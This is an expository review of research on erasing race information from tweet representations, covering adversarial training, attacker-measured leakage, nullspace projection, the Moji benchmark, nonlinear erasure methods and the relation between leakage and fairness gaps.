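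$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adversary}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

*L* is each network's loss and μ is the step size. If the sign before λ were a plus, the encoder would learn to help the adversary. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the label relative to predicting sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg set λ to 1 by default.

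To check the result, they froze the encoder and trained an attacker, a new network with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict the race label from the encoder's representations. Leakage is the attacker's accuracy above chance on tweets it did not train on. With chance at 50%, an accuracy of 56% means six points of leakage.

### What the attacker recovered

Without an adversary, the attacker recovered the race label from the sentiment encoder's representations 64.5% of the time. During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the training data, but the attacker reached 56.0% on the same development tweets. With 10,000 tweets, the standard error is about half a point, so the attacker's accuracy is clearly above chance. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. In the mention task, the attacker's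 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.1%, with almost no change in task accuracy.

Elazar and Goldberg called the gap between two identical networks surprising. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the adversary's loss measures the difference between two groups' representations only if the adversary is optimal, and that the representations keep changing during training. The gap may therefore arise because an adversary at 50% accuracy has not yet adapted to the encoder's latest changes, whereas the attacker can train on fixed representations.

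Elazar and Goldberg also tested unbalanced data, in which the two race labels are equally common overall but one is more common among positive tweets and the other among negative ones. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so it couldn't predict race from sentiment alone. Leakage was higher both with and without an adversary.

They then tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, increasing λ, or using several adversaries at once. The table shows how accurately the classifier predicts sentiment and the attacker predicts race.

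| Adversary | Sentiment, balanced data | Race, balanced data | Sentiment, unbalanced data | Race, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| One, standard | 64.7% | 56.0% | 76.8% | 60.6% |
| One, 8,000 hidden units | 65.0% | 57.1% | 73.6% | 68.7% |
| One, λ = 3 | 65.8% | 60.2% | 71.5% | 62.0% |
| Five | 63.8% | 54.8% | 71.5% | 58.6% |

Only the group of five adversaries left less leakage than the standard single adversary, and in the balanced data the improvement is hardly larger than sampling error. Two or three adversaries left more leakage than one. With ten adversaries, or with λ set to 5, the model didn't learn the sentiment task at all.

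Xia and colleagues found a similar limit with their toxicity classifiers. Their adversary's accuracy fell by only 2 to 10 points, depending on the dataset, and the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply after six to eight rounds of training.

Later work with different methods found the same weakness. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) used DIAL with BERT, a much stronger encoder. They trained it to make the adversary uncertain rather than wrong, because when an attribute has only two values, an encoder can make the adversary predict the opposite value every time, which leaves the information intact. On 151,000 test tweets, accuracy at recovering race fell from 81.2% to 58.2%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. They also proved that their method leaves no leakage under certain conditions,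 including an optimal adversary. The remaining eight points above 50% suggest that real training doesn't meet those conditions.

The problem also occurs outside text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, tested six adversarial methods for hiding people's gender in motion-sensor data. The methods' own adversaries scored between 0% and 18% on a scale that rises with a classifier's accuracy, while newly trained attackers scored between 56% and 66%. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes erasure with nonlinear adversaries as often incomplete. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the attribute by projection instead, partly because adversaries are hard to train.

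### Where the leak comes from

One possible explanation is overfitting, since the encoder might hide race in the tweets it trained on but not in others. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the adversary's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. For the mention task, the attacker still recovered race 64.3% of the time, so adversarial training had not removed the information even from the tweets used in training.

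They next looked at the encoder's two parts, the embeddings (a vector for each word in the vocabulary) and the recurrent layer that combines them. They swapped these parts between an encoder trained without an adversary and one trained with five adversaries.

| Recurrent layer | Embeddings | Race recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Five adversaries | Five adversaries | 54.8% |
| Five adversaries | No adversary | 59.3% |
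| No adversary | Five adversaries | 67.8% |
| No adversary | No adversary | 64.5% |

Replacing the recurrent layer raised the attacker's accuracy by 13 points, while replacing the embeddings raised it by 4.5, so most of the leak seems to come from the recurrent layer. But one hybrid leaked more than the encoder trained without an adversary, so the two parts' contributions aren't simply additive and the comparison is only a rough guide.

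Elazar and Goldberg repeated the adversarial training ten times with different random starting points and trained an attacker for each run. For 776 development tweets, at least nine of the ten attackers gave the correct label. Random guessing would produce about 107 such tweets. The AA-aligned examples include "Naw im cool" and "My momma Bestfrand died", and the white-aligned ones include "I want to be tan again" and "Ahhhhh so much homework".

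Tweets that the attackers labelled consistently contained words that were rarer in the training data than those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the encoder had too few chances to adjust its vectors for rare words, so these words stayed associated with one group. The difference in frequency is highly significant, but it doesn't prove this explanation. Unusual spellings are both rare and strong evidence of dialect, so they would reveal a tweet's group even if adversarial training affected all words equally.

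### Do the attackers generalize?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, argue that the 2018 attackers had learned quirks of one sample. They reason that if an attacker can't predict an attribute for new people, the leak won't bias the model's decisions about those people.

"Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited" repeats only the earlier mention-detection experiments, with gender and age as the protected attributes. It doesn't test race or use DIAL. Its data come from PAN16, a collection of tweets by 436 users, with gender and age annotated from their online profiles. After adversarial training, attackers predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5% on PAN16 tweets by users who were not in the training data. For gender, accuracy was 52.6% on a new set of tweets by 100 authors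 and 50.7% on another Twitter dataset. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, most results for both attributes were close to 50%, although age in blogs reached 55.1%. Attackers on an encoder trained without an adversary did little better on the new data.

This is good evidence that the gender leak was mostly specific to PAN16. The evidence for age is weaker, because Barrett and colleagues had no new Twitter data with age labels and could test the age leak only on other kinds of text.

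There are two reasons to expect race in DIAL to behave differently from gender in PAN16. PAN16 supplied about 370 training tweets per user, so one person's favourite topics can look like a sign of gender. This is less likely in TwitterAAE, which averages about 21 tweets per user. More importantly, DIAL's race label comes largely from the words themselves, so a word like "naw" that raises the AA score in one sample also raises it in another.

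Elazar and Goldberg's check fits this expectation. On 166,000 further tweets not used in adversarial training, the attacker recovered race 59.7% of the time, up from 56.0% on the development set. They don't specify whether they retrained the attacker for this test or whether the tweets came from new users. The tweets also share a source, a year and a labelling model with the training data. The result therefore shows that the adversary's effect weakens on new tweets from TwitterAAE, but Elazar and Goldberg didn't test other kinds of text, whereas Barrett and colleagues did. Barrett and colleagues call their findings "orthogonal" to the 2018 paper's main claim, that adversarial training doesn't always remove an attribute.

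Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise a different objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*: a representation can contain race without the task classifier using it. To measure use directly, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on TwitterAAE tweets in which sentiment and race were correlated to varying degrees, then measured its accuracy on tweets that went against the correlation. They compared this with the accuracy of a classifier trained on tweets with only one race label, where there was no such correlation to learn. The objection is sound, but adversarial training didn't significantly reduce the reliance on race on this stricter test either.

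### What hiding the label would achieve

Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that if a representation contains no information about the race label, a classifier trained on balanced data meets three common standards of fairness. It would meet the first, which requires that both groups receive positive predictions equally often, but not necessarily the other two, which require it to be equally accurate for both groups. Suppose an encoder handles AAE so badly that the classifier guesses at random for AA-aligned tweets, while it is always right about white-aligned ones. Half of each group still receives a positive prediction, so the predictions reveal nothing about the group. Yet the classifier recognizes every positive white-aligned tweet and only half of the positive AA-aligned ones. The proof fails here because it shows that two sums are equal and then treats their separate terms as equal.

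Elazar and Goldberg call DIAL "an extreme case" because its race labels are so closely tied to language. This and the 80% threshold probably make race easier to recover from DIAL than from ordinary text by people of known race. In PAN16, where the labels don't come from the wording, models trained directly to predict gender and age reached only 67.7% and 64.8%.

Even if adversarial training removed all information about the dialect score, the classifier's representation could still contain other signs of race. An attacker trained on DIAL's labels would not be trained to detect them.

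## Comparing erasure methods on DIAL and Moji

Attackers could still recover race after adversarial training, so researchers looked for ways to remove this information without an adversary. Ravfogel and colleagues developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which deletes parts of the vectors a trained encoder produces without changing the encoder itself.

### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total, or score, passes a cut-off. With weights *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the vector *x* = (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. INLP removes the part of *x* that lies in the direction of *w*. Because *w* has length 1, this means subtracting the score times *w*:

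$$x' = x - (w\cdot x)\,w = (2,\,1) - 2\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.8,\,-0.6)$$

The new score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. After this step every vector scores 0, so the classifier can't separate the groups. The vectors that score 0 make up the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name.

After INLP removes one classifier's direction, other directions usually still carry some of the same information. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes that classifier's direction too, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the most common label. With two groups, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues call an attribute "linearly guarded" when no linear classifier can beat that guess.

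A nonlinear classifier may still succeed. Suppose one group's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, finds no useful direction. (A line drawn by hand could classify three of the four vectors correctly, so in practice the guarantee applies to the classifiers that training produces.) But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for one group and −1 for the other, which separates them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same weakness in word vectors. INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

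Linear guarding can still be useful in a deep network, because the last layer is usually linear. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to that layer's input and then retrained the layer. They trained each round's classifier on tweets from one randomly chosen sentiment class, because an attribute can be undetectable in the full dataset but detectable within a single class, such as the happy tweets.

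They tested this on 100,000 tweets, using DeepMoji vectors and a sentiment classifier with one hidden layer. They measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap, the difference between two groups in how often the classifier correctly identifies members of a class. If it recognizes 80 of 100 happy AA-aligned tweets and 61 of 100 happy white-aligned ones, the gap is 0.80 − 0.61 = 0.19. They kept the two racial groups equal in size overall, and the two sentiment classes as well, but varied the share of happy tweets that were AA-aligned. When that share was 80%, 80% of the sad tweets were white-aligned.

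| AA-aligned share of happy tweets | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

INLP did little on balanced data. With an 80% skew it removed two-thirds of the gap, but accuracy fell by 17 points.

Part of that loss probably comes from the test data. Accuracy before INLP rises with the skew, which suggests that the test tweets were skewed too, so guessing sentiment from dialect raised accuracy. If the gap is equally large in both sentiment classes, 80% of the test tweets are in combinations of dialect and sentiment where accuracy is half the gap higher than it would be on balanced data, and 20% are in combinations where it is half the gap lower. The skew then raises overall accuracy by 0.8 × ½ − 0.2 × ½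 = 0.3 times the gap. Subtracting this gives an accuracy of about 0.71 before INLP and 0.63 after, a loss of 8 points.

### The Moji benchmark

*fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a software library in which a similar set-up, called Moji, became a standard test. The library implements 14 ways to reduce bias so that researchers can compare them under the same conditions. The paper takes its data splits from earlier work and doesn't give their sizes or skew, but its results offer strong clues about the skew. Most methods that reduce bias also raise accuracy on Moji, which makes sense if the training data are skewed and the test data are balanced. The standard model has an accuracy of 72.3% and a fairness score of 61.2. If that score is 100 minus the true-positive-rate gap in percentage points, the gap is 0.39. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept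 Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports nearly the same figures, 72.4% and 0.38, for DeepMoji vectors with an 80% skew.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3% | 61.2 |
| INLP | 73.3% | 85.6 |
| Rebalanced training data | 75.4% | 87.8 |
| One adversary | 75.6% | 89.3 |
| Several adversaries, trained to differ | 75.6% | 90.4 |
| The same, with adversaries also given the sentiment label | 75.0% | 90.9 |

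INLP does worst of the methods that reduce bias, though Shen and colleagues ran it only once and averaged five runs for the others. It was competitive on biographies labelled by profession and gender. The differences among the remaining methods are small. The library ranks models by their distance from a perfect 100 on both scales. For the methods near the top, nearly all of that distance is due to accuracy, which the noisy sentiment labels limit.

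Several of these papers misdescribe the data. Ravfogel and colleagues' caption describes the AA-aligned tweets as "written by black individuals", which nobody has established. Shen and colleagues correctly explain that the race label is based on language use, but their ethics statement says that, except in toy datasets, their experiments use attributes "that the user has self-identified", although no one in Moji stated their race. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, write that DIAL comes from the DeepMoji corpus, confusing the source of the tweets with the model that often encodes them.

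### Erasure beyond linear methods

Nonlinear erasure methods are meant to defeat any kind of attacker. FaRM (2022) and its successor KRaM (2023) use the rate-distortion function from information theory, which estimates how many bits it takes to describe a set of vectors to a given precision. Vectors that are more spread out take more bits. Both methods train a network to spread out the vectors within each group, so that tweets with the same race label no longer cluster together. Saillenfest and Lemberger object that the networks can damage unrelated information, and that someone could in principle reverse the functions the networks learn.

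Their own method, LEOPARD, is a projection like INLP, but it looks for one that makes the two groups' vectors follow the same distribution. It measures the difference between the distributions as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{AA} + \bar{k}_{WW} - 2\,\bar{k}_{AW}$$

Here *k* measures the similarity of two vectors. It is close to 1 if they are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. The three terms are the averages of *k* over pairs of AA-aligned tweets, pairs of white-aligned tweets, and mixed pairs. If the groups are thoroughly mixed, a tweet is as similar to the other group's tweets as to its own group's, and the result is zero. The user decides how many dimensions to keep. A "cascaded" version first uses an existing method to remove the linear information.

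Saillenfest and Lemberger compared the methods on 176,000 DIAL tweets with balanced labels, using vectors from a DeepMoji encoder fine-tuned for sentiment. They reimplemented FaRM and KRaM.

| Method | Race recovered | Sentiment accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 75.8% | 0.150 |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.071 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% | 0.066 |
| LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | 56.8% | 67.4% | 0.042 |
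| Cascaded LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | 57.2% | 70.2% | 0.051 |

LEOPARD leaks more race information and loses more accuracy than FaRM and KRaM. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of projection, which has to discard many dimensions to hide an attribute that a model encodes nonlinearly.

Akbari and colleagues found much more leakage in existing methods than Saillenfest and Lemberger did. Using BERT vectors, they could still predict race 12 points above chance on DIAL's mention task after applying the best earlier method, and 9 to 13 points above chance on the sentiment task. Chance on their sentiment task is 63.1%, because that share of the data is white-aligned. The different encoder may explain some of the difference in results, but their attackers were also stronger. They trained ten for each method, three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the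 most accurate, whereas Saillenfest and Lemberger averaged five runs of a standard network.

The choice of attacker can change the conclusion about whether a method has erased the information. In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, neural attackers did no better than chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. When the team reduced the number of dimensions, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there before the reduction, but in a form that the networks had trouble learning from.

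Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, relies on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC is high when tweets with similar vectors also tend to have the same label, and with a suitable measure of similarity it is zero only if vectors and labels are statistically independent. Obliviator trains a network to produce new vectors *Z* from the original vectors *X* by minimizing, in simplified form,

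$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,\text{race}) - \tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,\text{task}) - \tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X)$$

The first term penalizes information about race, and the others, with weights τ, reward information about the task label and the original vector. After each round, Obliviator finds functions of *Z* that are related to the task and the original vectors but uncorrelated with race, and uses their values as the input to the next round. Using multiple rounds matters because, in a test on biographies, a network trained in a single round never removed gender completely.

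Obliviator has a supervised form, which uses the task labels, and an unsupervised form, which does not. Both reduced the accuracy of predicting race to about chance on both DIAL tasks. The supervised form lost little task accuracy, but the unsupervised form lost noticeably more, since it has no labels to show which information the task needs.

### Reconstruction and independence

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham try to preserve everything except the attribute, so that they don't need task labels. They train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder *e* compresses a vector *x* into a code *z* and a decoder *d* rebuilds *x* from that code. Their decoder also receives the race label *c*. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

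$$\text{average of } \lVert x - d(z,c)\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,c)$$

The first term, reconstruction, penalizes the networks when the decoder can't rebuild the original vector. The code doesn't need to contain race for the decoder to do this, because the decoder gets the race label separately. The second term, independence, penalizes any race information that remains in the code. A larger λ puts more weight on erasure.

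The two terms fit together mathematically. If the code is independent of the label, the information it preserves about the original vector is

$$I(X;Z) = H(X\mid C) - H(X\mid Z,C)$$

The data determine *H*(*X* | *C*), the information in the vector beyond the race label. *H*(*X* | *Z*, *C*) is what remains unknown about the vector once the decoder has both the code and the label. Perfect reconstruction makes *H*(*X* | *Z*, *C*) zero, so the code then contains as much information as any code independent of race could. Simai and colleagues argue that Obliviator's way of preserving information is less sound because HSIC isn't a measure of information. Rescaling a code can change its HSIC even though it loses no information.

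The unsupervised autoencoder matched the supervised form of Obliviator on DIAL's mention task and was more accurate at low levels of leakage on the sentiment task. Three further types of attacker, used to check for remaining leakage, all scored within one point of chance on the sentiment task. On the mention task, where chance is 50.1%, they recovered race 52.9% to 57.3% of the time.

A statistical test that doesn't depend on an attacker also detected some remaining race information, though the dependence was weak. Simai and colleagues divided held-out tweets into 20 samples and tested each for dependence between code and label. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test found none. With 5,000, it found dependence in 13 of the 20 samples for the mention task and 10 for the sentiment task, compared with about one expected by chance.

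This is consistent with the theory, which describes an ideal code but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The theory also assumes that each vector combines the attribute with other content that is statistically independent of it. DIAL fits this assumption poorly because its labels come largely from the tweets' wording. If tweets about homework are more often white-aligned, the topic is evidence of the label, and no method can fully preserve the topic while hiding the label.

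Simai and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails, using artificial data in which each item had three content variables. They made the label depend on one of these variables and varied that dependence from none to complete. Attackers performed near chance throughout, and the two unrelated variables remained almost perfectly recoverable. The third became gradually harder to recover as its link to the label grew. If DIAL behaves similarly, erasure can still succeed, but it will remove some information about what people were writing about along with their dialect.

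### Leakage and fairness

Researchers often erase race from representations in the hope of fairer predictions. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) separate the problem of representations encoding an author's attributes from the problem of models predicting better for some groups than for others. They stress the need to understand how a training objective relates to the kind of fairness people ultimately want.

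Akbari and colleagues applied unsupervised Obliviator to DeepMoji vectors on DIAL and measured sentiment accuracy and the true-positive-rate gap as Obliviator removed more race information.

| Race recovered | Accuracy, balanced data | Gap, balanced data | Accuracy, 80% skew | Gap, 80% skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 0.136 | 72.4% | 0.382 |
| 75% | 75.3% | 0.103 | 70.4% | 0.235 |
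| 65% | 74.8% | 0.092 | 64.1% | 0.092 |
| 55% | 74.5% | 0.091 | 57.8% | 0.092 |

Lower leakage is associated with a smaller gap only up to a point. On the skewed data, reducing race accuracy from 65% to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by another six points without narrowing the gap. One likely reason is that DeepMoji represents sentiment less well in AAE, and hiding the dialect can't correct that.

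Leakage is also an unreliable guide to fairness when comparing different methods. LEOPARD leaked about three points more race information than FaRM and KRaM, yet its gaps were smaller, at 0.042 and 0.051 against 0.071 and 0.066. Its classifiers were also less accurate, and a classifier can narrow a gap by getting worse at the group it used to handle better. In *fairlib*, rebalancing the training data produced a fairness score of 87.8 with no loss of accuracy, although this method is not designed to hide race. For someone who has sentiment labels and wants a fair sentiment classifier, complete erasure may sacrifice more accuracy than necessary.

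Research on related measures, though not directly on leakage, has reached similar conclusions. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared bias metrics for 19 language models and found that scores for the models themselves don't necessarily correlate with fairness in applications. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, show that a model's associations between groups and loaded words can be independent of how fairly it performs.

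Good erasure can still come with small gaps. At a gap of around 0.04 on DIAL's sentiment task, Simai and colleagues' codes allowed about 70% accuracy, while unsupervised Obliviator barely reached 60%. But such results hold only for data like those tested. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee equal rates of positive predictions for two groups under every possible data distribution. A representation that gives a small gap on balanced tweets may therefore give a larger one when the mix of dialects and topics changes.
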